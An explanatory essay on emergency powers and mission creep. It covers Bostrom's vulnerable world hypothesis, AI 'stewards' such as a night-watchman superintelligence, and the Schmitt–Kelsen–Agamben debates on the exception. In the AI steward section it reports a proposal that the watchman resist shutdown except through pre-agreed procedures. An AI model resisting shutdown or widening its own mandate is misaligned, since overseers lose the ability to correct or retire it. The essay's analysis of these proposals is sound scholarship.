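# Emergency Powers and Whether a Mandate to Prevent Catastrophe Stays Limited

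## What is a catastrophe-prevention mandate, and how can it expand?

Emergency powers are extra powers that an authority receives or takes to meet a crisis, and that should end when the crisis does. Most democratic constitutions provide for them. According to *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on constitution-building, these provisions may allow a government to suspend certain rights, set aside some checks and balances so that the central executive can decide alone, and even delay elections. The aim is to protect lives and property, keep essential services working and get back to normal.

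An authority's mandate is its task, together with the powers and limits that go with it. A mandate for flood relief might let a minister requisition boats in three provinces for sixty days. A catastrophe-prevention mandate is different because the authority must act before the disaster and keep acting for as long as the disaster remains possible. Some writers on technological risk argue that civilization may one day become so fragile that only a very strong authority of this kind, perhaps with an AI in charge, could protect it. They describe its task as narrow, but whether it would stay narrow depends on institutions as much as on technology.

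When a mandate grows past its original limits, the failure is usually called mission creep. Journalists coined the phrase in 1993 for the United Nations mission in Somalia, which began as humanitarian relief and within a year became a hunt for the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid. Writers now use it well beyond military operations. Tech Policy Press' *The Anthropic Pentagon standoff and the limits of corporate ethics* applies it to analytical tools that began in military or intelligence work and are now available to police at every level in the United States.

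Legislators have a standard precaution, the sunset clause. UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause* defines it as a provision that gives a law an expiry date, so that Parliament can decide on the law's merits again after a fixed period. University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018) explains that in counter-terrorism law the clause may set a date on which all or part of an Act lapses, or it may trigger a review. Both forms address how long a law should last, but a mandate can also grow in ways unrelated to its duration.

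### Four ways a mandate can grow

A mandate can last longer, cover more subjects, reach more people, or use harsher means. An invented case shows all four.

Suppose someone releases an engineered virus, and parliament sets up a Pathogen Office. For two years the Office may read the order records of 400 licensed buyers of synthetic DNA, but only to find people building dangerous viruses. In that time it catches nobody. Its director takes this as proof that the deterrent works, and parliament renews the power, first for five years and then without limit. Meanwhile, an analyst notices that the same records also reveal illicit drug laboratories, and a short amendment lets the Office report those too. A careful attacker would avoid licensed suppliers, so the duty to file records soon extends to schools, breweries and anyone who buys a second-hand centrifuge. Then a suspect destroys a freezer full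 of samples before the police arrive, and the inspectors, who at first could only read records, gain the power to enter homes without a warrant and hold the occupants for a week.

A sensible legislator could have voted for every one of these steps. Growth alone does not prove abuse. If home-made viruses really are becoming easier to build, a broader mandate may be the right response. The four dimensions are independent. For example, an office can keep one modest power for fifty years, while a government can impose a brutal curfew and lift it after a week. Readers can use the dimensions to compare the same mandate at two dates, provided that somebody wrote down the original limits clearly enough to measure against.

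### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The strongest case for giving an authority such a mandate is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than especially careful technology policy.

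Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If physics had allowed someone to make one from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, any science student could eventually have destroyed a city. Bostrom thinks governments would probably ban nuclear physics, but the ban would not keep the method secret because researchers would guess the reason for it. Nor could governments collect all the world's glass and batteries. In the version he calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed and states enforce their prohibitions with informers, police raids and executions on the spot.

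The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

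- States lack the surveillance and interception they would need to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to carry out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

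Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), online by early February 2026, he said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization.

Bostrom argues that this kind of danger calls for a strong authority because milder remedies would be inadequate. He considers a general halt to invention unrealistic, and thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying, and he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which means over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Changing people's motives would also help little. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass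 destruction, might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people a given technology would require. It might be one, a hundred or ten thousand, with each order of magnitude about equally likely, and halving the residual reduces it by less than a third of one order of magnitude.

That leaves two general remedies. Preventive policing would let a state stop, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. Global governance would let the world settle the most serious conflicts of interest between states, such as an arms race in which whoever strikes first wins. Some dangers need both. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would put every other country at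 risk.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive preventive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. When the software flags something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens, and may speak to the wearer, send a drone or dispatch a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

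Bostrom calculates that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around $140, the whole world's population could be monitored continuously for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. This is a conditional calculation, not a forecast. A more recent estimate suggests how cheap one component has become. In *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates the cost of using AI to process images from 100 million American surveillance cameras. He assumes one frame per camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units in which AI companies price their models' work) and a price of ten cents per million tokens, which comes to about $30 billion a year, or roughly $300 per camera. That covers software to process pictures from existing cameras, but not tags, storage or officers, and a frame every ten seconds is much less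 than continuous video.

Bostrom's argument supports a narrow mandate. On policing, he says it supports only a capacity to suppress activities that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, which he puts at more than 99 per cent when defining the default condition. On global governance, it supports institutions that can resolve disputes that would devastate civilization if left unresolved. These institutions need not be legitimate or able to make states cooperate on anything else. As far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency.

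The mandate, then, is narrow almost only in subject matter. The Panopticon would cover everyone from its first day, although Bostrom mentions a partial version in which only a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tags. It also has no natural end, because Bostrom considers a world permanently vulnerable if no protective technology ever arrives. Nor does the mandate clearly limit the means, since almost any measure can look proportionate when the stakes are this high. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

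Even the limit on subject matter is fairly loose. The test for global governance is the size of the harm, but the test for policing is how strongly people disapprove of an act, and murder and many other acts that threaten no civilization pass it easily. Bostrom writes that the Panopticon, at $140 a head, would plausibly save money even apart from averting cataclysms, because of its "utility for regular law enforcement". He says many forms of crime could nearly disappear, and with them much of the cost of police, courts and prisons. The paper that sets out the narrow mandate therefore already describes a second use for the system. Bostrom lists this use as an advantage and does not propose to change the authority's task. But a finance ministry that had agreed to the system because it would pay for itself through burglary and fraud cases would hardly let the operators ignore those crimes.

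Surveillance could also be introduced for everyday purposes first and later be used to prevent catastrophe. Bostrom thinks society may drift towards near-total surveillance for the sake of convenience, advertising, or preventing child abuse and small-scale terrorism, until a Panopticon is only "one more turn of the screw" away.

### Building the machinery in advance

Bostrom doubts that people who accept his hypothesis could wait until a black ball comes into view before acting on it. Both superpowers acknowledged the nuclear danger for decades, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. The kind of surveillance system he describes would take many years to build and make reliable, but there might be only days or hours of warning, for example if a blogger worked out how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. The system would therefore have to exist already. He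 suggests that states might develop the capacity in advance and use very little of it at first.

This matters for all four kinds of expansion. In the Pathogen Office story, each expansion required new staff, new paperwork and time, which gave opponents a chance to respond. A system on standby has the reach and the means from the start, and only rules limit their use, so expansion requires just a decision.

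Bostrom recognizes this danger, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism": a society that builds such a system runs a risk even if nobody intends to abuse it. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home. For many years, officials turn them on only with a warrant and scrupulously obey the law. But the cameras would be hard to remove, and would still be there when worse people, or merely frightened ones, came to power.

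His proposed safeguard is "structured transparency". The designers would arrange the flow of information so that several independent parties must each give permission before the system operates, and any official sees only the facts the task requires, with names and faces removed where possible. He thinks that, with cryptography and machine learning, there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job well and is also "somewhat resistant" to other uses. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice. He notes that people might subvert the project while building it, that flaws might appear only after the system has run normally for a while, and that people elsewhere might copy even a faultless system without the democratic safeguards. The design also mainly prevents a single office from acting alone. It offers less protection when all the parties agree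 on a new use, as they did for every expansion in the invented case above.

Bostrom has two replies to those who would rather not build the system at all. A careful project begun in calm times might forestall a reckless one begun in a panic, and so lower the risk of totalitarianism. Even if the risk rose, general protection against easy mass destruction might be worth it. But he does not recommend the system. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and presents the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and governance, to be weighed against opposing reasons. Those are weighty by his own standards, since he told UnHerd that a global totalitarian surveillance regime that nobody could ever overthrow is one possible form of existential catastrophe.

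Bostrom says almost nothing in the paper about the drawbacks of strong governance, because he considers them well known. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) objected that futurists who look for new and unfamiliar benefits of strong governance should also look for new and unfamiliar harms. He also doubted that small groups are becoming steadily more destructive, having seen no data series that shows it. This second objection is stronger against anyone who treats the hypothesis as established than against Bostrom's conditional version, since a black ball could arrive without any such trend before it.

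Another objection, made by the astronomer Milan Ćirković in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is that the size of the apocalyptic residual is not fixed and that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of its members. Expanded surveillance and policing, even with good intentions, might therefore create more of the people they are meant to stop. He would rather map dangerous technologies in advance and work against totalitarian movements. His leading illustration is a character in a novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the effect is real, the authority's own conduct would keep giving it grounds for a larger mandate.

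### What an AI steward would add

In the Panopticon, software sorts the recordings and a human officer decides what to do. An AI steward is an AI system with lasting authority to prevent catastrophe on humanity's behalf. It would make the decisions in place of the officer, and perhaps enforce them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a version of this idea, the "AI Nanny," some years ago.

An AI steward would remove a practical limit on surveillance, which is the number of people needed to carry it out. Governments that want to watch everyone have needed staff to do it, and even the monitoring stations Bostrom describes are vast office complexes staffed around the clock. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance as AI takes over the work. Patel makes the same point about the United States, where he says much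 mass surveillance is already legal and manpower has been the bottleneck. A steward could cover another subject, or another million people, without hiring anybody.

Its supporters hope for an offsetting benefit, a mandate that the authority cannot quietly reinterpret. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, with a remit "narrowly scoped to maintain world peace". The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman's watchman would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary murders to national police. His limit is therefore based on the scale of the harm, whereas Bostrom's policing test is based on disapproval. The watchman's duties would still extend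 beyond what "world peace" suggests. It would also block or audit rival superintelligences, stop countries from claiming parts of space too early, prevent extortion in negotiations, and resist attempts to shut it down except through procedures agreed in advance. Changing its duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the major powers.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to other star systems by placing a superintelligence aboard every departing spacecraft to enforce a short universal code. Optionally, these watchmen could also enforce contracts and collect taxes. They could switch themselves off once the settled galaxies had drifted too far apart to harm one another, which would serve as a kind of sunset clause. Forethought would not trust any present government with surveillance on this scale. It bases its case on the expectation that engineers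 will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with "precisely specified remits", and cites structured transparency as a sketch of how. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the watchman would enforce only the narrow code.

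## Who decides when an emergency begins and ends?

If parliament lets the Pathogen Office search homes "during a serious biological threat", someone has to decide whether eleven unexplained cases of pneumonia in one town amount to such a threat, and later whether six weeks without new cases mean that it has passed. The German constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) argued that no law can settle these questions in advance, and that whoever settles them holds the highest power in the state. If he was right, the limits of an emergency mandate last only as long as its holder accepts them. Schmitt supported the Nazi regime from 1933, and scholars dispute how far this discredits his theory.

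### From legal rules to the sovereign

From 1915, Schmitt served in Munich with the army staff that administered martial law in Bavaria. He still held that post when socialist radicals proclaimed a soviet republic in the city in April 1919, and when government forces crushed it in early May. In 1922 he published *Political Theology*, which opens, in George Schwab's translation, with "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception."

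Schmitt's argument starts from the observation that legal rules depend on a normal situation: "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos." A rule that tenants must pay by the first of the month depends on banks opening, money keeping its value and a court hearing the landlord's complaint. Where none of this holds, a judge can still recite the rule but cannot sensibly apply it.

Schmitt adds that nobody can foresee an extreme emergency in enough detail to regulate it. Legislators cannot list the signs by which officials will recognise one or the measures that will end it. A law written for floods will not fit a mutiny. A constitution can therefore at most say who may act, not what that person will decide. If no one else controls this person, Schmitt says, then he or she is the sovereign, who decides both whether there is an extreme emergency and what to do about it.

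The same reasoning applies to the end of the emergency. If law works only in a normal situation, somebody has to judge whether the situation is normal, and Schmitt gives that judgement to the sovereign too. The sovereign therefore decides both when the state of exception begins and when it ends, and no external standard constrains either decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* points out that an unconstrained power to decide on the exception is also a power to decide what counts as one. Schmitt was aware that the judgement depends on who makes it, and notes that public order looks different to a militaristic bureaucracy, a self-governing body of merchants and a radical party.

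This view, that a legal order ultimately rests on a decision and not on a rule, is known as decisionism. Michael Hoelzl and Graham Ward, who translated Schmitt's *Dictatorship* (1921, English edition 2014), connect it with an older debate about private law. Judges must rule on every case brought before them, including cases that no statute covers, so some German jurists held that judges create law when they fill the gap. Schmitt found the same kind of gap in the constitution. But a judge who fills a gap settles a single dispute, usually subject to appeal, whereas Schmitt's sovereign may suspend the whole legal order.

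Schmitt also restricts his claim by saying that not every police measure or emergency decree is an exception. A true exception involves "principally unlimited authority", the suspension of the entire existing order. He allows that time limits, mutual control and a fixed list of extraordinary powers would make the question of sovereignty less important, although they would not remove it. Most modern emergency laws consist of such devices. Yet Schwab, in a translator's note, gives "exception" a much wider meaning in Schmitt's work, covering any severe economic or political disturbance that calls for extraordinary measures. This wider meaning is risky because an argument about the collapse of all order does not show that a government needs unlimited discretion in a banking crisis or an ordinary epidemic.

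### Two kinds of dictatorship

In *Dictatorship*, published a year before *Political Theology*, Schmitt draws a distinction that is more useful for judging mandates. He uses "dictatorship" in an old technical sense, to mean state power exercised free of legal restrictions to resolve an abnormal situation.

Under a commissarial dictatorship, an existing authority commissions someone to save the constitution. The dictator may suspend parts of it, but only to protect the whole, as Roman dictators did during terms of at most six months. A sovereign dictatorship aims to abolish the existing constitution and create the conditions for a new one. Its holders claim to act for the people, who have the power to make constitutions. Schmitt's main example is the revolutionary government of France in the 1790s.

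He sets a demanding standard for commissarial dictatorship. He compares it to self-defence, where the attack determines how much force the defender needs. The dictator's powers match the task, and the task must be to achieve a concrete result that will make the dictator redundant. He calls a dictatorship without such an aim "arbitrary despotism". By this standard, a permanent mandate to prevent catastrophe looks doubtful, because an authority that must ensure something never happens cannot reach a result that makes it redundant.

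The commissarial form also depends on someone other than the dictator to define the task, withdraw the commission if necessary and decide when the work is done. When the dictator takes over those judgements, the commission remains in name but no longer limits anything. Schmitt's account of Oliver Cromwell is an example. The Long Parliament made Cromwell captain general of its forces, which Schmitt classes as a commissarial dictatorship. In April 1653 Cromwell dissolved that parliament, the body that could have recalled him. He later told a new parliament that he feared it would be a sin to give back prematurely the power that God had entrusted to him. Schmitt does not call the result a sovereign dictatorship, because Cromwell appealed to God and not to the people, but only Cromwell could now decide when giving back power would no longer be premature.

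An appeal to the people has a similar weakness. After a dictator sets aside the old constitution, the people have no procedure for answering until a new one exists. Schmitt says such a dictator dictates even to the superior in whose name he rules.

The change can begin without a coup. An official with orders to restore calm may conclude that calm will not last while certain newspapers keep publishing, then that the electoral law produces the parties behind those newspapers, and finally that the constitution produces the electoral law. Each conclusion is a possible reading of the original task. This mission creep ends in a new constitution that nobody asked for. Hoelzl and Ward locate the danger at the point where a single agent has taken over legislative, judicial and executive power and the term has become unlimited. But by then the holder of those powers has usually been interpreting its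 own orders for some time.

### Three objections

Even if law can only name who decides, as Schmitt argues, it does not follow that one person decides everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that legal systems contain rules of competence as well as rules about conduct. Rules of competence state who may interpret and apply the rules about conduct, so a final decision may bind people even when it is wrong, without making the person who takes it a sovereign. A traffic court, for example, may have the last word on whether a driver was speeding without having the authority to rule the country.

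Legislators can use the same device for emergencies, letting one body declare an emergency, another act on it and a third end it, without predicting what the emergency will be like. Schmitt admits that law can name who decides, but he assumes it will name only one person or body. He takes this partly from Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist whom he praises for treating sovereignty as indivisible. Bodin thought it absurd that a prince should consult a senate or the people before suspending a law, because then the prince would rule at some times and the people at others. Many constitutional states work in roughly this way, so the arrangement is not absurd, though it may be slow.

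Schmitt answers that rules of competence also need normal conditions. A court cannot review anything if its judges have fled, and in a complete breakdown the usual channels would produce haphazard results and obstruct effective action. He is probably right about complete breakdowns, but floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks usually leave a parliament able to meet and judges able to sit, perhaps in a different building. Whether they can is a question of fact that people outside the government can check.

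Another difficulty for Schmitt is that many legal orders seem to manage without his kind of sovereign. According to the Stanford entry, nobody in many Western democracies could successfully suspend the law altogether. Such countries may be badly prepared for a radical emergency, but they plainly have legal systems. The entry concludes that Schmitt must mean that a legal order loses its legitimacy when no sovereign guarantees the normal conditions that make its results predictable. To defend that claim, he would have to show that predictability depends on a single guarantor rather than on police, courts, civil servants and ordinary habits of compliance working together.

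Decisions also need people to carry them out. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and his allies set up a military government in Berlin, and Silesia, Pomerania and East Prussia recognised it. The army leadership would not back him, workers held a general strike, and his government fell after four days. Kapp had declared an exception, but too few people acted on it. Schmitt could reply that Kapp was never sovereign. If so, we can identify the sovereign only afterwards, by looking at whom people obeyed, and the theory is little help to anyone designing a constitution.

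The need for support does limit a ruler's power, but more in some situations than in others. In a divided society, a ruler can side with one group's idea of normality and use that group to suppress the others. The limit would also weaken if an authority needed only a few people to enforce its decisions.

### Who should guard the constitution?

Schmitt's best-known opponent was Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who helped draft his country's 1920 constitution and sat on its Constitutional Court until 1929. The two argued over who should be the "guardian of the constitution", the body that decides whether other officials have broken it. In *The Guardian of the Constitution*, Lars Vinx translates the main texts and reconstructs each side's arguments.

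Kelsen argued for a constitutional court in a paper he gave in 1928. He pictured law as a hierarchy. The constitution authorises parliament to pass statutes, and a statute authorises a judge to decide a case. Officials at every level apply the rules above them with some discretion, and those nearer the top have more. For Kelsen, a legislator differs from a judge only in how much discretion each has. Everyone accepts that higher courts should review lower ones, so he saw no reason in principle to exempt statutes or government decrees from review. He thought the constitution would remain second-rate law without a court that could annul them.

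Schmitt replied in a 1931 book that constitutional provisions are often so vague that applying them requires a political decision. A court with this power would become a legislator, which would politicise the courts without making the disputes less political. He did not trust parliament either. According to *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, he believed that nineteenth-century parliaments had seemed reasonable because their members shared an opponent in the monarch and came from similar social backgrounds. The end of the monarchy and a wider franchise had weakened both conditions, so he turned to the president instead. In a 1932 review, *Carl Schmitt, The Guardian of the Constitution*, the Marxist writer Karl Korsch summarised the proposal as a "neutral power", an idea Schmitt took from the French liberal Benjamin Constant, in the hands of a president elected by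 the whole German people.

Kelsen answered within the year. He accepted that judges make political choices, but said that every judicial decision involves some political choice, so this could not disqualify a constitutional court in particular. His main objection was that the president exercises the power in question, and no institution is less suited to policing the limits of a power than one that exercises it, because nobody should be judge in their own cause. Kelsen also noted that Schmitt rarely considered that a president or a government might break the constitution.

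This objection is very hard to answer, since the president issued the emergency decrees under Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution. Constant meant his neutral power to stand above political conflict, but this president was a party to it. However, if judges also make political choices, as Kelsen concedes, a court is not purely neutral either. It has the more modest advantage that judges do not command the police and gain no new powers when they find that an emergency exists.

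A case soon tested both positions. On 20 July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used a presidential emergency decree to depose the government of Prussia, the largest German state. He said he was restoring order after deadly street fighting in the Prussian town of Altona. His own government had recently lifted the ban on the SA, the Nazi paramilitary organisation, and Vinx considers Papen's government as responsible for the disorder as Prussia's. The real aim was to take control of Prussia from the social democrats. Prussia went to court in Leipzig, where Schmitt represented the federal government.

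In October the court ruled that Prussia had not violated its duties and that the federal government could not permanently remove Prussia's ministers. But it let the federal government keep temporary control of the Prussian administration. Schmitt thought the court should not have examined the substance of the decree. Kelsen thought the court had treated the decree as unconstitutional and then, out of deference to the president, failed to annul its effects. He believed a proper constitutional court would have avoided this outcome. He may have been right, but nobody knows whether Papen would have obeyed such a court. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over as federal commissioner for Prussia.

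### Schmitt's support for the Nazi regime

Schmitt had not backed the Nazis before they took power, but he sided with them in 1933 and quickly became one of the most influential lawyers in the new state. That autumn he published a treatise that, according to Schwab, tried to give a one-party state an institutional basis. He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. Rivals pushed him out of his leading position in 1936. He never recanted after the war and never held another academic post.

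Some scholars think Schmitt's earlier work can be separated from this record. In Schwab's account, Schmitt wanted in the 1920s to preserve and strengthen the Weimar state against both Nazis and Communists. In 1932 Schmitt argued that only parties committed to the existing constitutional order should have an equal chance to win power, because, as he correctly warned, a militant party would use the state to shut everyone else out. Schwab is not a detached source, however, since he personally thanks Schmitt for help with the translation.

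Others, among them David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman, see continuity. They argue that Schmitt's hostility to liberal law and his fervent antisemitism disposed him to support the regime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a strong case, and adds that his late Weimar writings, which he presented as a defence of the constitution, are at times hard to tell apart from a call for more authoritarian rule.

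Schmitt's observation that rules cannot cover every case, and that somebody then has to judge, does not depend on his politics. Kelsen, whom the Nazis' supporters despised, also held that discretion exists at every level of law. The part of Schmitt's theory that was useful to a dictatorship is his further claim that the judgement belongs to one leader whom no court may review, and his arguments for that claim are his weakest.

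### Separating the power to act from the power to end

Even if someone must have the final say on whether conditions are normal, that person doesn't also need unlimited authority over everything else, such as command of the police. A constitution can therefore let one party decide that an emergency exists (the declarer), another use the emergency powers (the actor), and a third decide that the emergency is over (the terminator).

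There is a stronger case for barring the actor that uses emergency powers from deciding when the emergency ends than for barring it from declaring one. At the start of a disaster, delay can kill people, so a government may reasonably declare an emergency itself for a few days until parliament can meet. Ending an emergency is seldom as urgent, because an assembly that spends a week deciding whether to withdraw powers will usually do less harm than one that spends a week deciding whether to send help. By then the actor also has reasons to prolong the emergency. If it declared the danger over, it would lose staff, money and freedom of action, and might face awkward questions about what it had done. The actor will often know more about the danger than anyone else, so the body that decides should hear its evidence, but that knowledge does not justify letting the actor make the decision.

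The Weimar Constitution already had this kind of division. The president could take emergency measures, and the Reichstag, the federal parliament, could demand at any time that he suspend them. By July 1932, Vinx writes, this check no longer fully worked. The parties had been unable since 1930 to form a majority behind a parliamentary government, and Papen's government had just dissolved the Reichstag. One improvement would be that whoever uses the powers cannot dismiss the body that can end them, as Cromwell and Papen both did. Another would be to have the powers lapse unless that body renews them, because otherwise a deadlocked parliament can prolong an emergency, as the Reichstag did.

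A sunset clause can make emergency powers expire unless an independent body renews them. Schmitt would object that a paralysed assembly might let necessary powers expire during a real disaster, and that is a real risk. Legislators can reduce it by authorising a second body, other than the one using the powers, to grant one short extension.

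## Has the exception become a normal way of governing?

Schmitt's commissarial dictator uses the exception to restore the old order. In *State of Exception* (2005; first published in Italian in 2003), the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that governments no longer return to that order. He says that during the twentieth century they turned a provisional measure into a lasting technique of government, in democracies as well as dictatorships, and often without declaring an emergency. If he is right, a sunset clause offers little reassurance, because the normal condition it is meant to restore no longer exists.

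### A gap inside the law

In August 1914 the Swiss parliament gave the cabinet unlimited power to protect the country's security and neutrality. Citizens objected that this was unconstitutional. Jurists defended it by appealing to the constitution's stated aims, to a law of necessity that every state has, or to a gap in the law that emergency measures had to fill. Agamben thinks such efforts must fail, because a law that suspends the law authorises the absence of law. In his view, the state of exception is therefore neither inside the legal order nor simply outside it.

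Agamben explains this through the phrase "force of law". The French constitution of 1791 used it for the authority of statutes, which even the king could not change. Lawyers later applied it mainly to executive decrees that bind people as statutes do, although no parliament has passed them. In a state of exception, Agamben argues, laws remain valid without being applied, while orders that are not laws are enforced as if they were. The right to a trial may still be law but protect nobody, while a minister's order is enough to send people to prison. His extreme case is Nazi Germany. Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps, kept repeating that the Führer's words had the force of law.

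Schmitt took the Roman dictatorship as a model for the state of exception. Agamben prefers the *iustitium*, a word formed like "solstice" that he takes to mean a standstill of the law. When the Roman Senate thought the republic was in danger, it could call on the consuls to do whatever safety required and proclaim a *iustitium*. Cicero urged one as Mark Antony's army marched on Rome. Most accounts describe a closure of the courts and other public business, but Agamben reads it as a suspension of law itself, above all of the ban on killing a citizen without a judgement by the people. Historians have asked whether a magistrate who killed someone during a *iustitium* could be tried for it afterwards. Agamben argues that the magistrate had neither applied nor broken the law.

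Unlike a dictatorship, a *iustitium* created no new office but removed the limits on existing officials. Agamben therefore denies that Hitler was, technically, a dictator. The president had lawfully appointed him chancellor, and the Weimar Constitution stayed in place. A decree of 28 February 1933 suspended its articles on personal liberty. Because nobody revoked the decree, the whole Third Reich was legally a state of exception that lasted twelve years.

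The idea that the exception has become permanent comes from the German critic Walter Benjamin. In the eighth of his theses on history, written shortly before his death in 1940, he says the oppressed know that the state of exception is the rule. Agamben turns this against Schmitt, who justified suspending legal norms as a way to restore the conditions in which they apply. A suspension that never ends cannot restore those conditions. The argument holds, but only if the suspension has in fact become permanent.

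### Bare life

Agamben's explanation of why the exception spreads comes from an earlier book, *Homo Sacer* (1995). The title refers to a person in archaic Roman law whom anyone could kill without punishment but nobody could offer as a sacrifice. The jurist Leila Brännström explains in *How I learned to stop worrying and use the legal argument* (2008) that Agamben's *homo sacer* can claim nothing, whereas an accused criminal can still claim a trial and a lawyer. The *homo sacer* is left with "bare life", human existence without any legal or political standing. Agamben thinks power produces this condition by excluding people, and that it is not a natural state.

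In his view, modern states do this all the time, because they manage the health, safety and movement of whole populations. Judges, doctors, police officers and clerks act as minor sovereigns when their decisions protect some people and leave others exposed. He concludes that every citizen is in some sense a *homo sacer*, and that the concentration camp is the hidden model of modern politics.

The concept covers too much. As Brännström reads it, even deciding whether to spend money on safer roads would count. In *A Farewell to Homo Sacer?* (2021), the political theorist Sergei Prozorov doubts that it describes any actual person. Agamben's most extreme example is the prisoners in Auschwitz whom starvation and violence had brought to the edge of death. Yet Agamben also quotes some who survived and testified about what had happened to them, so even these prisoners were not completely destroyed.

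### The evidence from 1914 to 1940

The historical chapter of *State of Exception* is more useful for studying mandates. On 2 August 1914 President Raymond Poincaré placed all of France under a state of siege. Parliament did not sit for the first six months of the war, and many of the laws it passed afterwards simply handed its powers to ministers. One of them, in February 1918, let the government regulate the food trade almost as it liked.

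The siege ended in October 1919, but governments soon used the same method to defend the currency. In March 1924 Poincaré, by then prime minister, obtained special financial powers for four months. In 1935 Pierre Laval's government issued more than 500 decrees with the force of law to avoid devaluing the franc. Léon Blum led the left in attacking the practice as "fascist". Two years later, as prime minister, he asked for full powers to devalue the franc. Parliament refused him but gave the powers to his successor later that month. Édouard Daladier obtained decree powers in 1938 and broader ones after war broke out in 1939.

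This is good evidence that the use of emergency powers spread from war to other subjects, even exchange rates. It also shows how a power becomes respectable, since the people who had condemned it wanted it once they were in office.

Germany is Agamben's most serious example. Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution called for a further law to set the limits of the president's emergency powers, but parliament never passed it. Governments used the article more than 250 times, sometimes to deal with a falling currency. Agamben argues that Hitler could probably not have taken power without the nearly three years of presidential rule that came before. That is plausible, but two examples in his own chapter contradict his further claim that constitutional dictatorship "leads inevitably" to a totalitarian regime. France returned to peacetime politics after the state of siege it declared in 1914, and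 Switzerland did not become totalitarian either.

Agamben makes little of other cases in the chapter where emergency powers fell out of use. He mentions that Article 48 was used less between 1925 and 1929, when Germany was calmer, and that no French president had invoked Article 16, the emergency clause of the present constitution, since Charles de Gaulle in 1961. He argues that governments no longer need to declare emergencies because security has become their normal business. On that reasoning, both declaring an emergency and not declaring one support his thesis, so it is hard to see what could count against it. He does not count emergencies or compare those that ended with those that did not. Even the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys, who takes the book on its own terms in his review *Legalizing lawlessness* (2006), notes that Agamben's approach "eschews standard doctrinal and empirical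 research". Agamben's history shows that emergency rule can become routine in a democracy, but not that it has done so everywhere.

### Guantánamo and the amount of law in it

Agamben's main contemporary example is the military order that President George W. Bush issued on 13 November 2001. The Patriot Act, passed three weeks earlier, let the attorney general detain foreigners suspected of endangering national security, but required the government to expel or charge them within seven days. The order allowed indefinite detention and trial by military commission. Agamben argues that the men the United States then held at Guantánamo Bay were neither prisoners of war nor accused criminals, and that their detention was "entirely removed from the law".

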